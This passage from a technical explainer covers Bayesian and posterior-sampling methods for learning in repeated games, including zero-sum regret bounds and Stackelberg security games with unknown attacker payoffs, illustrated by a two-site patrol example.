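2. It solves each model as a single-agent problem, with the others playing as $P_S$ predicts. This gives a long-run value $q$ for each action in each model, and an average value $\bar Q$ over the models.
3. For each action, it calculates the average gain from learning that action's true value.
4. It adds this average gain to $\bar Q$ and chooses the action with the highest total.

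Learning a value produces a gain only if it changes the decision. If $a_1$ is the action with the highest average value and $a_2$ the runner-up, then

$$\text{gain}_a(q) = \begin{cases} \bar Q(a_2) - q & \text{if } a = a_1 \text{ and } q < \bar Q(a_2),\\ q - \bar Q(a_1) & \text{if } a \neq a_1 \text{ and } q > \bar Q(a_1),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table shows the results of this method for the trap with a discount factor of 0.75. Each long-run loss is the result of taking the stated action now and the best action for that value of $v$ from then on.

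| | Guard A now | Guard B now |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run loss if $v$ is 4 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Long-run loss if $v$ is 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average loss | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Average gain from knowing the true loss | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Average loss minus gain | 3.0 | 2.875 |

The defender guards B, since 2.875 is the smaller figure. But one round at B gives far less than perfect information. A full plan would keep the guard at A, because exploring loses about 0.06 on average at this discount factor.

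Both approximations can also explore too little. Suppose the defender starts with a probability of 0.8 that A is valuable. A single harmless hit lowers it only to 0.5, where guarding A is still better, so one-step lookahead assigns the experiment no value, however patient the defender is. A second harmless hit would change the decision, but one-step lookahead doesn't account for it. The perfect-information method also keeps the defender at A, at any discount factor, although a sufficiently patient planner would explore.

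### Several equilibria, and the cost of reaching the best one

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested these methods only in games where both players receive the same reward, so their experiments resemble two patrols working for one port authority more than a defender facing an attacker. The difficulty in such games is *equilibrium selection*. A game may have several equilibria, some better than others, and the players must all settle on the same one. One of the test games, the penalty game, pays both players these amounts on average:

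| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 0** | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| **Play 1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Play 2** | −20 | 0 | 10 |

Both players want to earn 10, but they can do so in two ways, and they incur the penalty if each tries a different one. Against a partner who chooses all three actions equally often, actions 0 and 2 each lose 3.3 on average, while action 1 earns 0.67. A cautious learner therefore plays 1, its partner learns to do the same, and neither can then gain by changing alone.

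Several earlier algorithms avoid this outcome through optimism. They favour an action if it could be part of the best joint outcome, even if the partner's past actions suggest it will go badly. The partner eventually learns to match the action, but the pair may incur the penalty many times first.

Whether players should try to coordinate depends on how much they value future rewards. In another test game, Opt In or Out, the first player can take a safe 6 for both players, or opt in to a stage where they each earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Suppose they choose at random until they first match and then repeat the successful choice. Opting in earns an average of 0 the first time, less than the safe 6. If the actions have no random errors, opting in is still the better policy when a reward one pass through the game later is worth more than three-quarters of the same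 reward now.

### What the experiments found

In each experiment, two copies of the same algorithm played each other in 30 runs. The main score was total discounted reward, which reflects both the reward lost while learning and the reward gained from it later. The comparison algorithms were FMQ, which favours actions that have often produced their highest reward so far; the general-purpose learner WoLF-PHC; and two optimistic methods.

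*A Bayesian Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning and Coalition Formation under Uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis, 2007) gives fuller results and adds the climbing game. In that game, the best equilibrium gives a reward of 20 and a safer one gives 16, but the players incur a penalty if one aims for the best equilibrium and the other for the safer one. The table shows how many of the 30 runs with a discount factor of 0.95 settled on a best equilibrium. The runs with the larger penalty also had noisier rewards, and in those runs the Bayesian and optimistic methods started with good information about which rewards were possible.

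| Method | Penalty game, −20 | Penalty game, −100 | Climbing game, −20 | Climbing game, −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookahead | 14 | 8 | 22 | 8 |
| Perfect information | 25 | 7 | 16 | 0 |
| Optimistic | 29 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Optimistic, weighted by the partner's record | 30 | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| FMQ | 30 | 0 | 21 | 15 |
| WoLF-PHC | 30 | 29 | 1 | 2 |

The two Bayesian methods earned the most discounted reward in all four cases, although they often settled on a worse equilibrium. In the last column, the perfect-information method earned the most without ever reaching the best equilibrium, well ahead of the optimistic method, which always reached it. The discount factor explains much of this. Earning 20 instead of 16 forever adds 4/(1−0.95) = 80 in discounted reward, less than a single penalty of 100.

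The advantage is smaller under other discount factors. With a discount factor of 0.999 in the climbing game with a penalty of 20, one-step lookahead still performed best, but the perfect-information method fell behind both optimistic methods. With a discount factor of 0.75 in the penalty game, WoLF-PHC outperformed the perfect-information method, which had incurred heavy early penalties in a few runs.

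The perfect-information method also did well compared with WoLF-PHC in games with several states. In Opt In or Out with few random errors and a discount factor of 0.99, it found the best policy in 18 runs, while WoLF-PHC found it in one. Its total undiscounted reward over 5,000 rounds averaged 12,116, compared with 9,108 for WoLF-PHC. At a discount factor of 0.75, WoLF-PHC found the best policy slightly more often, in 17 runs compared with 15, but still collected less reward, 9,217 compared with 11,819.

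The other multi-state game, Chain World, gives the players a reward of 10 for coordinating through five states and 2 for turning back at any point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the perfect-information method learned the full route in only 7 of 30 runs, and WoLF-PHC rarely reached the last state. The multi-state tests did not include one-step lookahead. In the single-state games, it took up to 25 times as long per decision as the perfect-information method, but still only half a millisecond.

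These experiments leave out much of what the Bellman equation covers. The Bayesian agents modelled their partners with fictitious play, so they could value information about their partners but could not plan to influence them, even though the partners were learning from the agents. Chalkiadakis also notes that adversarial games remain to be tested. The later chapters of the thesis apply the Bayesian approach to agents who form teams without knowing one another's abilities.

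### Neural networks that act on a belief

A neural network can learn to approximate the plan by training on many games drawn from the prior. This approach, *meta-reinforcement learning*, does most of the computation before play begins. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) trains two networks together. The first turns the history of play into an approximate belief about the other agents, separating their lasting traits from their current internal state. It learns by predicting their future actions. The second network chooses actions based on that belief and the physical state.

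The second network receives the whole belief, because a single hypothesis drawn from it would hide how uncertain the agent is. In the two-site game, a defender might draw the hypothesis that $v$ is 1 when the odds are even or when $v$ is almost certainly 1. Looking at A is useful in the first case and nearly useless in the second, but a policy that receives only the draw can't distinguish them. In experiments by Zintgraf and colleagues, their agent did better than agents that acted on such draws and agents that relied on memory without an explicit belief.

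*Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (Shih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies beliefs about both payoffs and opponents to the Lux AI Season 3 competition. Two fleets of spaceships play five matches on a partly hidden map. Only some tiles score points, and a team has to find them by occupying tiles. The scoring tiles stay the same for all five matches, so what a team learns in the first match is still useful in the last. The paper's agent, HORIZON, keeps a probability that each candidate tile scores points and updates it by Bayes' rule when the team's score changes. It also keeps a belief over four styles of opponent and mixes four policies according to that belief.

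HORIZON won 72% of its matches. RL², a network with memory across matches but no explicit beliefs about tiles, won 64%, and a network without memory won 52%. Between the first match and the fifth, HORIZON's win rate rose by 16 percentage points and RL²'s by 10. HORIZON's overall win rate fell to 65% without the component that reasons about scoring tiles and to 68% without the mixture of policies, so beliefs about payoffs seem to have mattered more here than beliefs about the opponent.

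Unlike a Bayes-optimal planner, HORIZON receives an extra reward during training for reducing its uncertainty, with a weight that declines over the five matches. Without this bonus, the improvement between the first and fifth matches fell from 16 points to 8. The bonus is a practical substitute for long-range planning, but it rewards information even if no later decision depends on it.

The training objective also determines how much reward an agent will give up for information. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to play three games in a row against an opponent it must identify for itself, writing notes after each game. The model is rewarded for its improvement from each game to the next. These improvements add up to the result of the last game, so losses in the first two games have essentially no effect on the total reward. A defender trained this way would look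 at A whenever a later round remained, however much it lost by looking, whereas Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agents count every loss.

In tic-tac-toe against a search program, MAGE succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for a similar method that rewards all the games and 41.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In Kuhn poker, a small card game, MAGE did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Both succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for an untrained model. These rates count a success in any game up to that point, so they rise over successive games partly because the model has had more attempts.

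Opponents can also manipulate an agent that has learned to adapt to them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained networks to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma against many randomly chosen strategies, without telling them which one they faced. The networks learned to identify an opponent and approach a best response within a single game. The researchers then froze one of these networks and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen network by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms.

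When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation, and both ended up cooperating. Agents trained from the start against a mixture of fixed strategies and other learners also came to cooperate. If the researchers told these agents whom they were facing, or removed the fixed strategies, the agents ended up defecting against each other. A zero-sum game has no cooperative outcome, so a defender who adapts in this way would face an attacker who learns to steer the defender, without the cooperation that followed here.

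## Posterior sampling against an opponent who may do anything

An attacker can manipulate a defender who forecasts its behaviour. The defender can avoid this by making no forecast. It still uses Bayes' rule to learn what the sites are worth, but it plays a minimax strategy, which gives the best worst-case expected payoff over everything the attacker may do. However, the minimax strategy depends on the game's payoffs, which the defender doesn't yet know.

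*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, deals with this by drawing one possible game at random from the defender's posterior. The defender plays the minimax strategy for that game for a while, updates the posterior and draws again. In the two-site game, if $v=4$ and $v=1$ are equally likely under the posterior, the defender is equally likely to draw either value. It guards A with probability 2/3 when it draws $v=4$ and 1/3 when it draws $v=1$. The draws also make the defender explore, because they vary while it is uncertain and vary less as it learns.

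### One episode, step by step

*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (Yueh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method for stochastic games. Two players play $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The game has $S$ states, player 1 has $A$ actions and player 2 has $B$. At each step, player 1 receives a reward between −1 and 1, and player 2 receives the negative of that reward. Neither player knows the transition probabilities $\theta(s' \mid s,a,b)$ or the payoff parameters $\lambda(s,a,b)$, which determine the reward distribution for each state and pair of actions. Both players see every state, action and reward.

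In episode $k$, player 1 does the following:

1. It draws a game $M_k$, meaning a full set of values for $\theta$ and $\lambda$, from its current posterior $f_k$.
2. It computes the minimax policy $\mu_k$ for $M_k$, working backwards from the last step. In each state, the immediate rewards plus the values of the states that may follow form an ordinary payoff table, and a linear program finds the minimax mixture.
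3. It plays $\mu_k$ for all $H$ steps.
4. It updates the posterior with the transitions and rewards of the episode:

$$f_{k+1}(\theta,\lambda) \;\propto\; f_k(\theta,\lambda)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1}\theta(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h,b_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H} d_{\lambda(s_h,a_h,b_h)}(r_h).$$

Here $d_\lambda(r)$ is the probability of reward $r$ under the parameter $\lambda$. The formula conditions on the opponent's actions $b_h$ but has no factor for how likely the opponent was to choose them, so player 1 infers nothing about the game from the opponent's choices. Whether this matters depends on what the opponent knows.

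### Why the regret grows slowly

The benchmark for regret here is the equilibrium value of the true game. Let $V(M)$ be the minimax value of game $M$ over an episode, and let $J_M(\mu,\nu)$ be player 1's expected total reward in $M$ when the players use policies $\mu$ and $\nu$. If $M^*$ is the true game and $\nu_k$ is whatever player 2 does in episode $k$, then

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V(M^*) - J_{M^*}(\mu_k,\nu_k)\right].$$

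Yueh and colleagues bound the expectation of this sum, averaged over the prior as well as over chance events in play.

The proof first replaces the unknown benchmark, the value $V(M^*)$ of the true game, with $V(M_k)$, the value of the game player 1 drew. Player 1 drew $M_k$ from the posterior, which is the distribution of $M^*$ given the history. $M_k$ and $M^*$ therefore have the same distribution given the history, so $V(M_k)$ and $V(M^*)$ have the same expectation.

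Next comes the minimax property. In the drawn game, $\mu_k$ guarantees at least $V(M_k)$ against every policy, including the one player 2 actually uses. So $V(M_k) \le J_{M_k}(\mu_k,\nu_k)$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(M^*) - J_{M^*}(\mu_k,\nu_k)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[J_{M_k}(\mu_k,\nu_k) - J_{M^*}(\mu_k,\nu_k)\right].$$

The right-hand side compares the same two policies in the drawn game and the true game. However well player 2 plays, player 1 only has to account for how much the two games differ in the situations that arise during play.

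That distance shrinks with experience. After $N$ visits to a combination of state and actions, the drawn and true games typically disagree about it by an amount of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, apart from logarithms. Every step adds a visit, and the sum of $1/\sqrt N$ over $n$ visits is about $2\sqrt n$. There are $KH$ steps spread over $SAB$ combinations, and an error about one transition can affect the rewards of up to $H$ later steps. Multiplying these together gives the theorem:

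$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(K)] \;\le\; 37\,HS\sqrt{ABHK\,\log(SABHK)}.$$

The regret per episode falls roughly as $1/\sqrt K$. If both players use posterior sampling with independent draws, the same expression bounds the absolute value of the expected regret, so neither player gets far ahead of the other.

The constants in the bound are far too large to predict how long learning takes. Yueh and colleagues test on a small grid game with 81 states, four actions per player and ten steps. For this game, the bound exceeds the largest regret possible with rewards between −1 and 1 until nearly 12 billion episodes have passed.

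In the two-site game, the regret can be calculated exactly. Suppose the defender believes the high value has probability $b$ and draws a new value from that belief every round. It guards A with an average probability of $(1+b)/3$. If the attacker strikes B, the defender loses $2(1+b)/3$ on average, which equals the average equilibrium loss under its belief, so the regret is zero. If the attacker strikes A, the average loss is higher by $b(1-b)$, which is 1/4 when $b = 1/2$. But only strikes on A can reveal $v$, so an attacker who doesn't know $v$ can cause regret only through strikes that may also reveal it to the defender. Over any number of rounds, such an attacker can cause a total regret of at most about 1.8, averaged over the two values of $v$.

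### PSRL-ZSG, the earlier version

The approach goes back to *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar, 2021). Their algorithm, PSRL-ZSG, plays a stochastic game that never ends or restarts, and its benchmark is the average reward per step in equilibrium. It assumes the agent knows the rewards and has to learn only the transitions.

PSRL-ZSG divides a game without natural episodes into episodes of its own, and draws a new game from the posterior at the start of each. An episode ends as soon as it is one step longer than the last one or the number of visits to some combination of state and actions has more than doubled since the episode began. Early episodes are therefore short, which helps exploration, and later ones are longer.

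Apart from logarithms, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$W S\sqrt{ABT},$$

where $W$ is an upper limit on how much the starting state can matter to the agent's total reward in the long run. (The paper calls this limit $H$ and writes $A$ for the number of pairs of actions.) An earlier optimistic algorithm, UCSG, had a bound that grew as $T^{2/3}$ under the same assumption about the game. That assumption is that, whatever fixed policy the opponent uses, the agent has some way to get from any state to any other in a limited expected time. Without it, an opponent could lock the agent into a bad state before the agent had learned to avoid it.

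*A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2024), the published version of the work, contains no experiments. The stated reason is that it is very hard to set up an experiment with a meaningful result when the opponent can do anything.

### A predator, a prey and three opponents

Yueh and colleagues ran an experiment in which a predator and its prey move on a 3 by 3 grid whose edges wrap around. Player 1 is the prey, and its reward at each step is its distance from the predator, scaled by $1/\sqrt8$. At each step, each player chooses a direction, then moves that way with probability 0.75, the opposite way with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.1. An episode lasts ten steps from a random start.

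The prey always used posterior sampling, and the researchers averaged 50 runs against each of three predators:

- One knew the true game and played its equilibrium strategy.
- One used a form of fictitious play, in a game that it estimated from past frequencies.
- One used posterior sampling itself.

The prey's regret was highest against the predator who knew the game, stayed close to zero against another posterior sampler, and was lowest against fictitious play. The definition of regret partly explains this ranking. A predator playing its equilibrium strategy keeps the prey from earning more than the equilibrium value on average, so regret against it can't be negative, but the other two predators make mistakes that the prey can exploit.

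Both players knew the rewards before play began, so the experiment tested how well the method learns transitions, not payoffs. It was also a mild test of what an opponent can conceal, because each player's movement depended only on its own choices. The predator could not stop the prey from learning how its own moves worked, whereas an attacker can hide A's value by never striking there.

Low regret in this sense means that the agent does about as well as equilibrium play, which may be much worse than a best response. If the attacker strikes B in every round regardless of $v$, a defender who starts at even odds loses 1 per round forever. Its average regret is zero, because 1 is also the average of the two equilibrium losses. The safe exploitation methods described earlier can reduce that loss by giving limited weight to a forecast.

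### Attackers who know the game

Six years before this proof, O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020) reported in *Matrix games with bandit feedback* that Thompson sampling fails badly in zero-sum games with unknown payoffs. Their example has one unknown number, $r$, equally likely to be 1 or −1. The learner and the opponent each pick 1 or 2. The learner receives $r$ if both pick 1, loses 1 if both pick 2, and otherwise gets nothing.

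Suppose that $r$ is 1 and the opponent, who knows this, plays its equilibrium strategy of always picking 2. The learner should then always pick 1 and earn 0, which is the value of the game. But its even odds lead it to draw $r=-1$ in half the rounds, and the minimax strategy for that game is to pick 1 and 2 equally often. It therefore picks 2 in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time. Since the opponent never picks 1, the learner never sees $r$, its posterior never changes, and it keeps losing an average of 1/4 per round forever.

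The two papers don't contradict each other, because they differ in two assumptions. The first is whether to average regret over the prior. O'Donoghue and colleagues fix $r$ at 1, while Yueh and colleagues average over both values of $r$. If the opponent picked 2 in every round whatever $r$ was, then in the half of cases where $r=-1$, the learner would lose 1/4 per round in a game whose value is −1/2. This gain of 1/4 relative to the value would cancel the learner's regret of 1/4 per round when $r=1$, so its average regret would be zero.

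The other is what the opponent may know. Yueh and colleagues state their bound for any learning algorithm that player 2 might use, but they define a learning algorithm as a rule whose only input is the history of play. An opponent who knows the true game from the start doesn't fit that definition. Such an opponent can pick 2 when $r=1$ and mix equally when $r=-1$, which holds the learner to the game's value in the second case. The learner's regret is then 1/8 per round even after averaging over the prior. (The predator who knew the true game falls outside the theorem for the same reason.)

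The proof fails at its first step if the opponent knows the game, because the drawn game then no longer has the same distribution as the true one. A correct posterior would include a factor for how probable the opponent's actions were under each possible game. This factor cancels only if it is the same for every game, as it is when the opponent looks only at the history.

The same thing can happen in the two-site game. The table gives the defender's average regret per round if it uses posterior sampling and starts with even odds.

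| Attacker | $v$ is 4 | $v$ is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always strikes B | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Knows $v$; plays minimax if it is 4, always strikes B if it is 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The second attacker's choices reveal information about $v$. If $v$ were 4, it would have less than a 2% chance of striking B ten times in a row. After ten such strikes, a defender who knew the attacker's rule would be 98% sure that $v$ is 1, but the posterior in the formula stays at 1/2. Including the missing factor would require an opponent model, which this method was meant to avoid.

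An opponent who knows the defender's strategy seems less dangerous than one who knows the game. The proof does not require the drawn policy to stay secret, as long as the opponent learns about the true game only from the history.

### Posterior sampling against itself

O'Donoghue and colleagues left open whether plain posterior sampling works in easier conditions, such as self-play between learners with the same information. When they tested it on rock–paper–scissors with noisy, unknown payoffs, it did well in self-play but lost heavily to an opponent who knew the payoffs and the learner's strategy and always played the best response.

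*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, October 2026) gives a proof for self-play, with one learner controlling both players. The learner tries every pair of actions once. Then, in each round, it draws one payoff table from the posterior and has both players use an equilibrium of that table. The result holds for each fixed game, rather than on average over a prior as in Yueh and colleagues' work, provided that the game has only one equilibrium and the noise is normal with a known variance.

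The *duality gap* measures performance as the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to a best response against each other's current strategy. The expected total of this gap over $T$ rounds grows as $\sqrt T$, or only as $\log T$ if the equilibrium is pure. Small errors in the payoffs keep slightly shifting the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium but don't change a pure one, where only a rare large error leads to a wrong action.

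Abe and colleagues also find the exact coefficient of $\sqrt T$, which depends only on the equilibrium probabilities and the noise. If every loss in the two-site game had normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, their formula would give a total gap of about $4.8\sqrt T$ for either value of $v$, or an average of about 0.05 per round over 10,000 rounds.

The main difficulty in the proof is showing that the learner keeps collecting the data it needs, since nothing forces it to explore after the first few rounds. Abe and colleagues show that in every round, however little the learner has seen, its draw has at least a fixed chance of being close enough to the true table. When it is, both players use all their equilibrium actions, so the learner sees the payoffs that matter. This argument depends on controlling both players. In the game with the unknown $r$, the learner can't observe $r$ unless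 the opponent cooperates.

Simulations compared posterior sampling with two methods designed to explore, one of which was an optimistic method by O'Donoghue and colleagues that both players used. The simulations ran for 100,000 rounds on six kinds of game, including random games with 50 actions per player. Posterior sampling ended with the smallest average total gap on all six, including one with several equilibria, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

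### Optimism

The optimistic method treats every uncertain payoff as being as high as the data reasonably allow. O'Donoghue and colleagues adapt a standard algorithm of this kind, UCB (upper confidence bound), to games. If the learner has seen the pair of actions $(i,j)$ a total of $n_{ij}$ times with an average payoff of $\bar A_{ij}$, it uses

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \bar A_{ij} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2T^2mk)}{\max(1,n_{ij})}},$$

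where $m$ and $k$ are the players' numbers of actions and $T$ is the number of rounds. It then plays the minimax strategy for the table $\tilde A$.

With high probability, $\tilde A$ is at least as large as the true table everywhere, so its value is at least the true value. The learner's strategy guarantees that value if $\tilde A$ is right. If the learner earns less on average, it can only be because the players reached pairs of actions whose payoffs it had overestimated, and seeing those payoffs shrinks the overestimate. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret against the equilibrium value is at most

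$$1 + 2\sqrt{mkT\log(2mkT^2)}.$$

This holds for every fixed game and every opponent, including opponents who know the game.

In the two-site game, an optimistic defender assumes that $v$ is 1 until the evidence says otherwise. If $v$ is 1, an attacker who always strikes B causes a loss of 2/3 per round, which is the equilibrium value, so the strategy that defeats posterior sampling gains nothing here. If $v$ is 4 and the attacker always strikes A, the defender's regret is 4/3 per round. But A is undefended during most of those strikes, which gives the defender evidence about $v$. If the defender abandons its assumption once damaging hits outnumber harmless ones by five, when the odds against the assumption are about a thousand to one, it does so after 12.5 rounds on average, with a total regret of about 17. This protection has a drawback, since posterior sampling incurs less regret against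 an attacker who doesn't know $v$.

K-learning, the second method in the paper, is Bayesian. It computes a single strategy from the whole posterior, with a bonus for uncertainty, so an unlucky sample can't make it play as if the game were worse than it probably is. In the game with the unknown $r$, it always picks 1. O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the methods on random games in which the learner had ten actions and the opponent had five. In one test, the opponent played a random mixed strategy that changed every 50 rounds. In the other, it knew the payoffs and the learner's strategy and played the best response. They also tested Exp3, a general algorithm for adversarial settings that keeps regret low against the best single action in hindsight and doesn't use the opponent's actions.

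| Method | Changing strategy: average payoff | Rounds below zero | Best reply: average payoff | Rounds below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 0.787 | 2.3% | 0.027 | 37.4% |
| UCB for games | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| UCB that ignores the opponent | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |

The methods that earned the most against the careless opponent were among those that did worst against the informed one, although posterior sampling did poorly against both. Exp3 can exploit a weak opponent because its benchmark is the best single action rather than the equilibrium value.

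*Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (O'Donoghue and Lattimore, 2021) traces the failure of posterior sampling to draws that are too pessimistic. In its example, the game is worth −1/4 to the learner on average over the two values of $r$. Mixing equally, as the learner does after drawing $r=-1$, is worth only −1/2, even by an optimistic estimate that includes a bonus for uncertainty. The paper's method, VBOS, solves an optimization problem in each round to find the strategy with the highest optimistic estimate. On a random game with 50 actions per player, VBOS had the lowest regret both in self-play and against a best responder who knew the game. Posterior sampling did moderately well in self-play and very poorly against the best responder.

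The theorems separate these methods less clearly than the experiments do. The regret bound for VBOS averages over the prior and assumes that the opponent's strategy depends only on the history. The proof for K-learning makes the same assumption about the opponent, although the paper presents its bounds as holding for any opponent. Under those conditions, the theorem of Yueh and colleagues gives plain posterior sampling a bound of the same order. The support for using VBOS and K-learning against informed opponents comes from these experiments, while UCB also has a proof.

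Qiu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL*, keep the random draw but tilt it toward games that are good for the learner:

$$p_t(M) \;\propto\; p_0(M)\; e^{\gamma V(M)}\; L_t(M)^{1/2}.$$

Here $p_0$ is the prior, $L_t(M)$ is the likelihood of the transitions seen so far, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the tilt. They increase $\gamma$ in proportion to $\sqrt T$ for a game of $T$ episodes. Their regret bound also grows as $\sqrt T$, and it holds against any opponent as long as the true game is fixed. Their learner knows the rewards and has to learn the transitions, but the tilt has a similar effect on unknown payoffs. In the two-site game, if the chance of drawing $v=1$ is 0.5 without the tilt, $\gamma = 3$ would raise it to 0.88. If $v$ is 1 and the attacker always strikes B, the defender's regret would fall from 0.33 to 0.08 per round.

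All of these bounds grow as $\sqrt T$. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that grows only as $\log T$ against any adaptive opponent, but it uses a weaker benchmark, the best result that a single fixed action can guarantee. Its algorithm, Maximin-UCB, builds an optimistic payoff table and plays the action with the best worst case in that table. If the game has a pure equilibrium, the benchmark equals the equilibrium value. The two-site game has no pure equilibrium, and a defender limited to one action can hold its average loss to 2 by guarding A if $v$ is 4, and to 1 by guarding B if $v$ is 1. In either case it could lose 50% more per round than a minimax defender and still have no regret by this measure.

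## Defenders who must learn what attackers want

So far, the attacker in the two-site game has gained whatever the defender lost, but real attackers often want something else. A gang may choose a site for what it can resell, and a defender who knows its own losses exactly may have little idea what the gang would gain. The defender then has to infer the attacker's unknown payoff parameters from the attacker's choices.

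### Committing first and watching the response

Security researchers usually model this problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower observes the probabilities and plays a best response. Here the defender leads, and the attacker follows after watching the patrols long enough to learn how often each site is guarded. The attacker still can't tell where the guard will be on a given day.

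Take the two-site game with $v = 4$, which the defender now knows. The attacker gains $a$ from an unguarded strike on A, 1 from an unguarded strike on B, and nothing from a guarded site. If the defender guards A with probability $p$, the attacker expects $a(1-p)$ from A and $p$ from B, so it strikes A whenever $p$ is below the threshold

$$\theta = \frac{a}{a+1}.$$

As before, the defender loses $4(1-p)$ on average when the attacker strikes A and $2p$ when the attacker strikes B, so the defender's best commitment is right next to the threshold, on whichever side it loses less.

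| Attacker's gain at A | Threshold | Best commitment | Attacker strikes | Defender's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | just above 1/2 | B | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | either | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4/5 | just below 4/5 | A | 0.80 |

Theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower picks the action the leader prefers, which gives a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* exactly at the threshold. If the players moved simultaneously, the defender would lose 4/3 in equilibrium for every value of $a$. Its minimax strategy limits the loss to the same amount without knowing $a$. Knowing $a$ therefore reduces the defender's loss per round by 0.33 against the first attacker in the table, by nothing against the second and by 0.53 against the third.

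Each strike narrows the possible values of $a$. If the defender commits to $p = 0.6$ and the attacker strikes A, then $a$ is at least 1.5. If the defender then commits to 0.75 and the attacker strikes B, $a$ is at most 3. A defender who started with the three values in the table would now know that $a$ is 2. A defender without such a list can keep testing the midpoint of the remaining range of thresholds, and ten strikes reduce that range to less than a thousandth of its original width. Bayes' rule eliminates the same values, because a best responder's choice has probability 1 or 0 under each value of $a$, apart from ties. The relative odds of the remaining values don't change.

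A strike on a guarded site is as informative as a damaging one, because the defender learns from the attacker's choice of target. The defender also learns more by inferring $a$ than by forecasting from counts of the attacker's past actions, because $a$ determines how the attacker would respond to patrols it has never faced.

A target's *best-response region* is the set of defender commitments that lead an attacker to choose that target. With two sites, the regions are two intervals that meet at the threshold. With more sites, they are flat-sided shapes in several dimensions, and the defender has to find all their boundaries.

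### A different attacker each day

In a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, the follower's type is random, and the leader must choose one commitment for all types. Earlier work on learning in repeated versions, such as *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), assumed that the leader knows the payoffs of every possible type and must learn only how common each type is. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and measures regret against always using the best commitment for the true game.

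The feedback the leader gets after each round is decisive. With *action feedback*, it sees only the follower's action. With *type feedback*, it also learns which type acted, but not that type's payoffs. A defender might get type feedback if investigators identified the gang after every attack.

Action feedback can make learning exponentially slow, because the responses of different attacker types can mask one another. Suppose the defender wants attackers to hit a harmless decoy, and two equally common types do so only if $p$ lies in one narrow window. Below the window, the first type strikes A and the second strikes B. Above it, they swap targets. In both cases the defender sees strikes split evenly between A and B, so it can't tell whether to raise or lower $p$ and has to try the possible windows one at a time. If it knew which type had struck, it could go back to halving the range.

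Bollini and colleagues prove that if each of the follower's payoffs takes $L$ bits to write down, then for every learning algorithm there is a game in which its regret is of order $2^{2L}$ after a number of rounds of the same order. The numbers of actions and types in that game don't grow with $L$. With 32-bit payoffs, the regret is of order $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion. They describe the result as proof that no algorithm can bring average regret to zero, but for any one game, the theorem doesn't rule out successful learning after that many rounds.

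With type feedback, Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm that works in epochs. Each epoch has a tolerance $\varepsilon$, which starts at $1/K$ for $K$ types and halves every time. In each epoch, the leader does the following:

1. It repeats any one of the commitments still under consideration for about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, estimates how common each type is, and selects those with an estimated frequency of at least $2\varepsilon$.
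2. It finds the best-response regions of the newly selected types. To test a commitment on a type, it repeats the commitment until that type appears, which takes about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.
3. It discards every commitment that the estimates show to be clearly worse than the best. Those that remain fall short of the optimum by at most $14K\varepsilon$.

The leader can put off learning about rare types because mistakes about them have little effect on its average payoff. An epoch lasts about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and loses an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$ in each, so its total loss is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. By the last epoch, $\varepsilon$ has fallen to about $1/\sqrt T$. With high probability and apart from logarithms, the regret is at most of order

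$$K^2\sqrt T + \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a polynomial in the number of types, the number of follower actions and $L$, if the number of leader actions is fixed. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$, even if the leader knows all the payoffs. The regret may also grow exponentially with the number of leader actions, and this is unavoidable even with a single type, which is a serious limitation for a defender with many possible patrols.

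### Stackelberg games with changing states

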